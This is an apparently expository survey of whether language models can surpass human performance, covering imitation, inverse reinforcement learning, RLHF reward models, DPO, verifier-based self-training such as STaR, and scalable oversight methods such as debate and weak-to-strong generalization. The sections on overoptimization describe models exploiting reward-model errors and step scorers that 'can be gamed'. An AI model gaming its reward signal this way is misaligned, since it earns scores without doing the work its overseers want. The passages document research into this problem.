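A small model of his shows how exact interpolation can be. Suppose the answers to a family of questions depend on three unknown quantities, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, whose true values are 10, 3 and 2. One person has observed that $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 15$ and $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 9$. Half the difference gives $w_2 = 3$, but this person can't tell how the remaining 12 divides between $w_1$ and $w_3$. A second person has observed the same total and that $w_1 + w_2 - w_3 = 11$. This person can work out that $w_3 = 2$, but not how the remaining 13 divides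 between $w_1$ and $w_2$. Neither can work out $w_1 - w_2 - w_3$, but a model trained on both sets of records can calculate it as 15 − 2 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 5.

This works because both people wrote down only what they had observed. Cunningham conjectures that if they instead answered every possible question, splitting evenly whatever they couldn't tell apart, the model would learn the average of their beliefs. For $w_1 - w_2 + w_3$ it would give 5.5, even though the first person had seen that the answer was 9. He concludes that language models work so well only because people tend to write about what they know.

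He also distinguishes four standards people may have in mind when they call a model superhuman. Each compares the model's average squared error with a different human benchmark.

| Standard | The model's error must be no larger than |
|---|---|
| Weak | the average error of the individual people |
| Medium | the error of the people's average answer |
| Strong | the error of the best single person |
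| Super-strong | the error of whichever person is closest on each question |

Zhang and colleagues define passing the quality ceiling as beating the strong standard. The super-strong standard is much more demanding because it compares the imitator, on each question, with whoever turned out to be closest to the right answer. Cunningham argues that removing noise and combining specialists can easily satisfy the first three standards, but that only interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge could satisfy the fourth.

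He uses "priors" to mean the assumptions a learner uses to fill in what it hasn't seen. People and models may extrapolate differently from the same records, and sometimes the model may do better. A model trained on astronomical observations could pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed, much as Kepler found the ellipses in Brahe's tables. The user would have to word the prompt carefully to get the discovery out. If asked where Venus will be on June 16, the model should predict an astronomer's reply, and so repeat the accepted theory. It should predict the observation itself if the user has it complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

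Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without being able to explain it. For example, most people can tell a persuasive speech from a dull one, but few can write a persuasive one. If a model learns to predict such judgements accurately, a program can search for the text the model rates highest, and may find one that none of the judges could have written. This requires training on people's judgements as well as their examples, so it supports the case for human feedback as much as the case for imitation.

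Cunningham had little evidence for performance at the fourth standard. In 2023 he couldn't come up with a clear question that a language model could answer but no human could. His nearest candidates were tasks like writing a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode, or translating between two languages when no living person speaks both, which he hadn't seen anyone test. Part of the difficulty is that many benchmarks treat human answers as correct, so a model loses marks when it is right and the human labellers were wrong.

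Cunningham (2026) has since written, in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, that models trained with human judgement as the ground truth rarely show superhuman performance, whereas models trained against the real world can extend human knowledge. This is compatible with his earlier list, which described what imitation could do in principle, but it suggests that he now expects less from interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge in practice.

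### Inferring what the demonstrator was trying to do

A demonstration is also evidence about a goal, and once that goal has been inferred, a program can search for a better way to reach it. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) traces to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is close to optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a program to maximise that reward. From recordings of people parking, for example, the method might infer that drivers want to end up between the lines without touching another car. The program could then learn to park in spaces that none of the recordings include.

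The standard form of the method doesn't perform much better than the demonstrator. If the drivers always need three attempts, then three attempts must be about right under any reward that makes them look near-optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call this a critical flaw. A reward of zero everywhere is also a degenerate solution, because it makes any behaviour optimal.

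Their method, T-REX, starts from several poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It learns a reward $\hat{r}(s)$ for each situation $s$, such that the rewards in a better demonstration add up to more. For two demonstrations $A$ and $B$, the predicted probability that $B$ is the better one is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in B} \hat{r}(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in A} \hat{r}(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in B} \hat{r}(s)}$$

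A reward of zero everywhere gives a probability of 1/2 for every pair, so the ranking rules it out. The learned reward reflects what makes some demonstrations better than others, so the program can use it to outdo the best of them. In the racing game Enduro, for instance, the learned reward was highest when the player's car was passing another. A program that maximises it will try to pass more cars than any demonstrator did.

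Brown and colleagues trained T-REX on 12 ranked runs by partly trained programs for each of eight Atari games. T-REX beat the best run in seven of the games and more than doubled that run's score in four. In Enduro, the best run scored 84 and T-REX averaged 587. When trained on runs by human novices, T-REX beat the best human run in three of five games. In Video Pinball, it averaged about 20,000 points, against 4,210 for the best novice. But it scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and it scored well below the best novice in Ms Pacman. Both games involve navigating a maze while balancing several aims, and a dozen poor runs may not show a trend simple enough for T-REX to extend.

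The method needs a ranking as well as demonstrations, so someone has to judge which runs are better. In some tasks, Brown and colleagues avoided this by recording a learner's runs and assuming that the later ones were better than the earlier ones. In a simulated running task, the best of the demonstrations covered a distance of about 12.5, and the program trained on these time-ordered runs covered about 51. The program also needs to practise. T-REX played 50 million frames of each Atari game to learn how to maximise its inferred reward, so it gained most of its skill through trial and error, working towards a goal inferred from the demonstrations.

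Sometimes the demonstrator knows what to do but can't show it. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, had people steer a simulated robot arm with a game controller that moved it along only one axis at a time, though the arm can move in several directions at once. A policy cloned from these demonstrations copies their slow, segmented movements.

Li and colleagues instead used the demonstrations to learn how close each situation is to the goal, ignoring the actions. With a decay factor of 0.95, a situation ten steps before the end gets a value of $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, and a situation twenty steps before the end gets about 0.36. The robot earns reward for moving to situations of higher value. Earlier versions of this idea gave low values to anything the demonstrators hadn't visited, which discouraged shortcuts. In Li and colleagues' version, if the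 robot leaves the familiar path at 0.36 and rejoins it at 0.60, the unfamiliar situations on the way get values in between.

On a simple grid, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically and needed 32 steps to reach the goal. The program could also move diagonally and averaged 25.2 steps, close to the minimum of 24, while none of the other methods tested did better than the demonstrator. On the real arm, the cloned policy took 100 seconds to pick up a cube and the new one took 12, which the paper rounds to ten times faster. The robot was clearly faster than the demonstrations, but a person could pick up the cube by hand in a second or two, so it overcame the limits of the controller rather than those of human skill. The method also needs a well-defined end state and a simulator to practise in.

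Researchers have tried the same approach on language models. *Escaping the Verifier* describes training a model to write answers that a second model can't tell from an expert's, which requires expert answers but no way of checking them. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares such methods with ordinary fine-tuning. On the school maths problems of Cobbe and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 70.1% after fine-tuning on demonstrations, 85.8% after training on a reward inferred from demonstrations, and 89.0% after training with an answer key. So fine-tuning left much of the demonstrations' value unused, at least on this task. But on a set of medical questions, fine-tuning gave a Llama model better results than the other methods that didn't use an answer key.

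What a demonstrator leaves out may also be the reasoning behind an action, like the failed attempts missing from the one-line factorisation of 5,959. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, try to fill in such reasoning for experts that never explain themselves, such as programs that solve poker games. They show a language model a situation $x$ and a description of the expert's choice $y$, and ask for eight explanations of why that choice is right. Each explanation $z$ gets the score

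$$\Delta = \log P(y \mid x, z) - \log P(y \mid x)$$

which measures how much reading it helps the model to predict the expert's choice. If the model gives "fold" a probability of 0.3 unaided and 0.6 after reading an explanation, $\Delta$ is about 0.7. An explanation that leaves the probability at 0.3 scores zero, and the researchers discard it. They train the model on the two best explanations for each situation, followed by the expert's choice, and repeat the process for up to three rounds. The explanations needn't resemble what the expert did, since a poker solver has no reasoning in words. They only have to be useful to the model.

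On small poker games, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model came within numerical error of the solver, though this result counts the best of several answers, chosen with the solver's help. The benefit was clearer in unfamiliar situations. On card ranks the model had never seen in training, its choices differed from the solver's by 0.72 on Yang and colleagues' measure, compared with 2.11 for a model that had imitated the actions without any reasoning. The model also won money from that imitator in a much larger poker game, with about a billion possible situations. The solver's near-perfect play is the target in these games, so success means matching the demonstrator.

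Yang and colleagues tested LeAct on stacking cubes in a simulator, using demonstrations from leading AI models. They set aside 20 tasks that none of those models had fully solved. The demonstrators' best attempts at these tasks put 49% of the cubes in the right place, compared with 40% for plain imitation of their successes on other tasks and 58% for LeAct. The lead is modest, the measure gives credit for unfinished structures, and the demonstrators were not people. But the model did better than its demonstrators on problems for which it had no successful example to copy, which neither a vote among them nor a choice of the right specialist could have achieved.

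## The view that human judgement takes a model further than human examples

The third view is based on the tacit knowledge that Cunningham describes, which lets people recognise better work than they can produce. If people have this knowledge about the tasks they give language models, training on their judgements could take a model further than training on their examples.

Cunningham compares this to a gap psychologists have measured in memory, where people are much better at recognising whether they saw a word earlier than at recalling it. His other example is image generation, where algorithms that only roughly match the average person at recognising what is in a picture are far better than the average person at making one.

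Human judgement can take a model further than human examples only if people can rank work better than their own and the model sometimes produces such work, since judges can't reward attempts the model never makes. Ordinary variation in a model's attempts helps produce such work. Suppose the quality of the attempts follows a bell curve and a judge always picks the best one. The best of 4 attempts is about one standard deviation above the average, and the best of 100 is about two and a half. If training makes the model routinely produce work of that quality, the judge can repeat the process from the new average.

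### How judgements become a training signal

Developers usually start with a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and people mark which ones they prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people rank four to nine responses at once, which is efficient because ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons.

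The developers then fit a reward model $r$ to these comparisons. It is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The Bradley–Terry formula of 1952, which T-REX applied to ranked runs of Atari games, turns two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

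The formula predicts that people will choose a response 73% of the time if it scores one point higher than the alternative, and 88% of the time if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so developers can put the zero anywhere. The formula assumes that preferences are consistent. If raters as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

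Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model $\pi$ to get high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the new model is 100 times as likely as the old one to give a response, the penalty is about 0.46 points. The average of the logarithm over the new model's responses is the KL divergence, the measure of distance between two sets of probabilities used in the averaging argument. The penalty keeps the model from giving the same response every time. It also keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

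The model that maximises this reward exactly has probabilities

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's starting odds against its rival by about 7.4. So a single round of training changes the odds among responses that the starting model could already give. A response that the starting model would almost never give stays rare unless its score is very high, and in practice the model may never produce it during training. Developers can get further by repeating the cycle, with people comparing the improved model's responses.

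### Comparing examples with judgement

Stiennon and colleagues tested this on Reddit posts, which often include a one- or two-sentence summary by the poster. They fine-tuned models on these summaries, then trained them further on people's comparisons of summaries, about 65,000 of which they released. Hired labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only from examples. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, the figure was about 65%, even after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries. That model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, though it had been fine-tuned and given feedback only on Reddit posts.

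This falls short of passing the quality ceiling. Each comparison was with whichever author had written the post, so the result shows that the model beat a typical author, not the best one. Cunningham adds that the labellers had explicit criteria for a good summary, while the authors, as far as he could tell, had no particular reason to meet them. The researchers also lacked the resources to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, since the comparisons alone had taken thousands of hours. Some of the gain may therefore come from replacing casual writers with careful labellers rather than from replacing examples with judgements.

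The experiment by Ouyang and colleagues is fairer in this respect, because one team of about 40 contractors supplied both the demonstrations and the rankings. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts and used it for reinforcement learning. In 73% of comparisons, labellers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the version trained only to imitate the demonstrations. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model hadn't just learned the tastes of a few people.

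InstructGPT learned from the rankings as well as the demonstrations, so it had more human data than the model it beat. The researchers also didn't compare it with answers written by the contractors. The experiment shows that judgements can improve a model that has already learned from examples, but not that the model surpassed the people who wrote those examples.

Developers have since moved much of the judging from people to models. Cunningham cites a 2023 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 79% of the time when the model was trained on another model's ratings, and 80% of the time when it was trained on human ratings. The preference pairs for Olmo 3 relied on the difference in strength between two models, and no person ranked the responses.

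Cobbe and colleagues compared fine-tuning on written solutions to mathematics problems with using a trained verifier. They fine-tuned a model briefly, had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether it reached the right number. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict these labels. On a test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. A 6-billion-parameter model using this method did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems, apparently because it memorised their answers.

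Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating from their results, that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the problems with fine-tuning alone. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a model with only 1.3 billion parameters that reached 81.5% with a verifier. It scored 68.2% without the verifier, after fine-tuning on problems and solutions generated by GPT-3.5, so better examples also accounted for much of the improvement.

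This is evidence that judging is easier to learn than solving. It isn't evidence that human judgement is better than human examples, because the verifier's labels came from an answer key. Developers now often skip the trained verifier and use the answer key as the reward in reinforcement learning, as Yang and colleagues describe in their survey of training beyond human supervision.

### Judging single steps

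A model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, and a person who reads the solution can catch the mistake. Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model on final answers alone and another on people's judgements of individual steps in 1,560 solutions. They used each reward model to choose among 96 solutions written by their fine-tuned model.

| How they chose the solution | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
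|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward model trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models helped a lot, but the human labels added little. Surprisingly, the reward model trained on final answers gave scores that agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained to predict. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their school problems. On a short problem, the easiest way to predict whether the answer will be right may be to check the arithmetic so far.

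*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels, using harder problems, a stronger model (GPT-4) and far more feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The researchers mostly showed the labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model had scored highly, because these reveal its mistakes. The final reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution, so a ten-step solution with 0.98 at every step would score about 0.82.

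This reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems in a 500-problem sample of MATH, choosing among as many as 1,860 attempts per problem. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 attempts per problem, it picked a correct answer for 72.9% of problems, compared with 63.8% for the reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on identical sets, using their large reward model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels worked better than training on final answers at every amount of data. The researchers didn't train GPT-4 to write better solutions, so these results are about choosing among solutions it could already write.

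Human step labels are expensive, and researchers have found substitutes. One is to complete a solution many times from a given step and count how often the answer is correct. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language.

Reward models that score individual steps have also proved less robust than early results suggested. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that they typically fail on problems harder than those in the MATH benchmark, and do worse there than language models prompted to criticise each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a model trained to score steps can be gamed just like one trained to score answers, and uses checks written as programs instead.

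### Why a reward model should help at all

A reward model learns only from the recorded comparisons. Developers could skip it and train the language model directly on those comparisons, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make each preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Using a reward model usually produces better models than DPO, even though it can lose information about what people chose but cannot add any, and the responses that the language model writes during training contain no new human judgements.

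Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, first proved that under ideal conditions the two routes end in the same place. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly those scores that are the log-probabilities of some language model. Fitting it to the comparisons then amounts to choosing a language model $\hat\pi$, with $r(x,y) = \log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied output leads to probabilities proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, and

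$$e^{r(x,y)} = e^{\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)} = \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

This is the language model that direct training would have found. In practice, the two routes gave different results when Swamy and colleagues tested them on the Reddit summaries, using the same comparisons, starting model and training algorithm for both. On the longer route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers trained on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting model's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the directly trained model's, and this difference stayed about the same when they used only part of the comparisons.

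The difference didn't come from extra training steps, and generating summaries for nearly three times as many posts barely helped. The best-supported explanation was that judging well is simpler to learn than writing well. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. Judging a route only requires knowing that it should reach the goal without going through a wall, which a few examples can teach. Learning to walk the maze from examples requires learning the right direction at every point. With limited data, a model can learn the simple rule first, and reinforcement learning can then use that rule to find the directions.

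If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. It disappeared when they scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a particular human summary. A judge has to know that human summary to apply this score, and a model that knows it could write it out.

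These tests cover a single kind of task and fairly small models. If the explanation is right, the two routes would perform equally well with unlimited comparisons. The explanation gives a reason to expect a reward model to get more out of limited human data, but it doesn't imply that judgements can ultimately take a model further than examples. That still depends on whether people judge better than they perform.

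### Optimising the score too hard

A reward model only approximates what people prefer, and enough optimisation will find responses it scores too highly. Cobbe and colleagues saw this with their verifier, which chose better answers as the number of solutions it could pick from grew to 400, and worse ones after that. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising harder against their reward model first improved summaries and then made them worse, until people liked the higher-scoring summaries less.

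Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Since human labels are expensive, they let a reward model of 6 billion parameters stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against those, and tracked the true score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed

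$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula is for picking the highest-scoring of $n$ responses and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the size of the drift penalty). For picking the best of $n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the curve looks like this:

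| Distance $d$ | Responses to choose from, $n$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0.80 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-$n$ from runs with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted a run with 60,000. Random errors in the reward model's scores can't easily explain the decline in the true score. If the errors vary as much as the true scores, then under simple assumptions half of any apparent gain is real, so the true score keeps rising, but more slowly. A falling true score suggests that the reward model is systematically wrong about some unusual responses.

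Skipping the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. The drift penalty didn't help much either in Gao and colleagues' experiments, since it had about the same effect as stopping training early.

Larger reward models and more comparisons did help, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have worked out by how much. They model responses as having independent qualities drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If people make $M$ comparisons, a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt, and the KL divergence may not exceed $K$, the average improvement over the starting model is at most

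$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The second term in the minimum comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. The best of $2pM$ draws from a bell curve is about $\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ standard deviations above the average. The formula also suggests that the divergence permitted during optimisation should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it grows faster, the reward model's errors dominate.

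By this formula, human feedback has no fixed ceiling, but further progress soon takes far more comparisons. Increasing the number of relevant comparisons $pM$ from a thousand to a million raises the maximum improvement from about 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations, or by 38%. Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained real reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, even though real reward models can learn about many similar responses from one comparison and the theory mostly leaves this out. The limit applies to improvement over a given starting model, so people can go further by comparing the improved model's responses, as long as they can still tell which are better.

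### What raters fail to appreciate

Both of these studies replaced human raters with a stand-in that was right by definition. Real raters make mistakes, and collecting more comparisons doesn't correct a mistake that most raters share. Silver and Sutton argue in their essay on experience that human feedback also limits what a system can learn, because the system can't discover a better strategy if the raters underestimate it. If chess players had to score moves by how good they looked, they would mark down a winning sacrifice that they mistook for a blunder, and training would teach the system to play such sacrifices less often.

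The objection is weaker when people rate results. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was good without understanding the recipe. But the consequences of a business plan or a medical theory may take years to appear, and until then a rater has to judge the plan or theory by how it looks. Yang and colleagues note that rating also becomes more costly as reasoning traces get longer, and that raters may need help from models to find the errors on tasks near or beyond expert level.

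Several proposals try to give them that help. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*, which builds up a training signal for hard problems from the solutions to easier ones. In the version that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes, $\text{Amp}(M)$ stands for a person who answers questions with access to a model $M$. Developers train the model to imitate what the person and the model answer together, then give the person the improved model, and repeat:

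$$M_{k+1} \approx \text{Amp}(M_k)$$

Suppose a person has to decide whether a long contract contains a loophole. They might ask the model what each clause permits and whether any two clauses conflict, then combine the answers. Once trained to imitate the combined answers, the model can answer the question about the whole contract by itself, and the person can use it to compare ten contracts. The model still learns by imitation, but the person can give better demonstrations as the model improves.

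Amplification works only if people can break hard questions into easier ones, and if mistakes in the easy answers don't build up over the rounds. Christiano and colleagues showed that models trained with it could learn complex behaviour in algorithmic environments. Such problems often divide neatly into smaller ones, but it is less clear that the task of judging an original scientific idea can be divided this way.

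In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in the same year, two models argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. They hoped that pointing out a flaw in a false argument would be easier than defending it. Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

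These judges lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. Silver and Sutton's objection is about judges who have the information but don't see its significance. The evidence that debate helps such judges is weaker. Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), used weaker models as judges. The judges did better with debate than alone when they couldn't see the text, but the results were mixed when the debaters had no extra information.

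A simpler form of help is a model that points out errors to the rater. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports. Such help extends what raters can reward, at least where a person can confirm an error once the model has pointed it out.

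A different response is to accept that the raters are weaker than the model and rely on the model to generalise beyond them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, tested this with a small model in place of the human raters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, at the level of GPT-2, and measured how much of the performance gap between the two models GPT-4 closed. If the weak model scores 60% and GPT-4 would score 90% if trained on correct labels, a score of 75% closes half the gap.

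On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap, so it had not simply learned to repeat its supervisor's mistakes. When the researchers added a term to the loss that encouraged confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a theoretical account in which the student's gain in accuracy roughly equals how much it still disagrees with the supervisor after training. A student that reproduces every label therefore gains nothing, but a student will ignore some of the supervisor's errors if it can't easily fit them using what it already knows.

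Small models are an imperfect stand-in for human supervisors. Language models learn from human text, so they may reproduce human errors much more easily, and more often, than a small model's errors. None of the methods worked consistently on every task, and the results were particularly poor for training reward models, where the methods would be most needed for learning from human feedback.

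## The view that self-generated data with an outside check has no human ceiling

Human raters can reward only the merits they can see, but a program that checks proofs applies the same rules to every step, even when no one can follow the whole argument. Supporters of the fourth view think that a model with such a verifier can keep improving past the human level. The model generates its own examples and trains on those that pass, so it has better examples for the next round. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, expect machines trained this way to surpass people at tasks that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however complex they are for humans.

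Silver and Sutton rely on the same idea when they argue for learning from experience, and add that any fixed procedure for generating data will soon fall behind the model.

### Where the new information comes from

In the simplest version of this method, the model writes several solutions to each training problem, and the verifier marks each one right or wrong. The developers discard the wrong solutions and train the model on the rest with the ordinary imitation loss. They then repeat the process with the improved model.

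It may seem that a model can't learn anything from text it wrote itself. But the verifier adds something the model didn't have, which is the knowledge of which solutions are right. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives solution $y$ to problem $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if the solution passes and 0 if it fails. The solutions that survive the check have probabilities

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)\,p(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y r(x,y)\,p(y \mid x)$$

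where $Z(x)$ is the model's pass rate on the problem. The KL divergence between the surviving solutions and the model's usual output is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \log \frac{1}{Z(x)}$$

A solution that passes the check gives the model no new information if the model always passes, and $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits if it passes one time in eight.

Each attempt takes computation. A model that passes the check one time in eight needs about eight attempts per correct solution. One that passes one time in a thousand needs about a thousand, though the check then provides only about 10 bits of information. The computation can still be worthwhile, because checking a solution, such as the factors of 5,959, is often much easier than finding it. After training on the solutions that passed, the model finds similar ones in fewer attempts, so the same amount of computation is enough for harder problems.

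The averaging argument still applies to this loop, but it no longer implies a human ceiling. A perfect imitator of the surviving solutions would be as good as those solutions, which are all correct. In effect, the demonstrator is the model with its failures removed, and it improves with every round. The argument only covers the training problems, though, so researchers have to test whether the improvement carries over to new ones.

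Whether the loop can pass the knowledge ceiling depends on the verifier. An answer key covers only problems people have already solved, while a proof checker can confirm an answer nobody knew.

### Training on reasoning that reaches the right answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to reasoning traces, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where people put grapes just before checking out (in a grocery cart). The questions came with answers but no explanations. With ten worked examples in its prompt, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for every question, and the researchers kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. They fine-tuned the original model on this reasoning, had the fine-tuned model attempt all the questions again, and repeated the process until the scores stopped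 rising.

The loop stalls when the model can't solve any more of the training problems, because it learns nothing from the ones it fails. Zelikman and colleagues dealt with this by showing the model the right answer and asking it to explain how to get there. They then removed the answer from the prompt and trained the model on its explanation as if it had reached the answer unaided. LeAct's explanations of a poker solver's moves work in a similar way.

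The hints helped most with addition. The model initially got less than 1% of two-digit sums right, and a single round raised this to 32%. It learned several lengths of number at once with the hints, whereas without them it had to master each length before it made progress on the next. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% of sums right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on sums and answers without the working.

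On the everyday questions, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. With the loop, it scored 68.8% without the hints and 72.5% with them. A fine-tuned model 30 times as large scored about the same (73.0%). People score 89%, so the loop improved a weak model considerably but left it well below the human level.

Zelikman and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rank explanations of the same answers, and the crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer the model's explanations to people's. The researchers think this shows how hard it is to get people to write good explanations, which is a reason to look for other training data. They don't conclude that the model explains as well as a person can.

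With five options per question, however, a random guess is right one time in five, so the loop also keeps some bad reasoning. One common fault was to state that the answer must have some property, assert that the chosen option has it, and stop there. Hints can make this worse, since a model given the answer can write a justification that doesn't support it. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried hints in preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*. They got many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning, and left hints out of their method.

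They mainly wanted to know whether a model learns more from its own solutions than from people's. They trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems. For each maths problem, the model wrote 32 solutions, and the researchers kept at most ten that reached the right answer, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data. They tested programs by running them. As in STaR, they started each round of fine-tuning from the original model.

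Fine-tuning on these solutions worked substantially better than on the human-written ones, especially for the largest model. This comparison gave the self-generated data an advantage, because people had written only one solution per problem. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a second test on about 5,000 maths problems, using one solution per problem, either from the model or from a person. The model's solutions still gave better results.

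They suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions that resemble what it would write itself. The solutions don't have to be its own, since a smaller PaLM 2 model also learned more from the larger model's solutions than from human ones. But the test used only the 5,000 problems that the large model had solved at least once. For the remaining third, only the human solutions were correct, so the test doesn't show whether human examples are more useful on problems that the model can't solve.

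Repeating the loop helped a little. The largest model solved 41.9% of the MATH test problems after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many attempts per problem. In theory, each round can only raise a lower bound on the log-probability of solving the training problems. Performance on those problems rose steadily, but most of the improvement on new problems came in the first round. On the programming problems, the second round made test results worse, probably because the model overfit the small set of training problems. This evidence suggests that a model can't improve indefinitely by practising on the same few thousand problems. The scores are old, and recent models solve nearly all of the MATH problems.

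### Learning from failed attempts too

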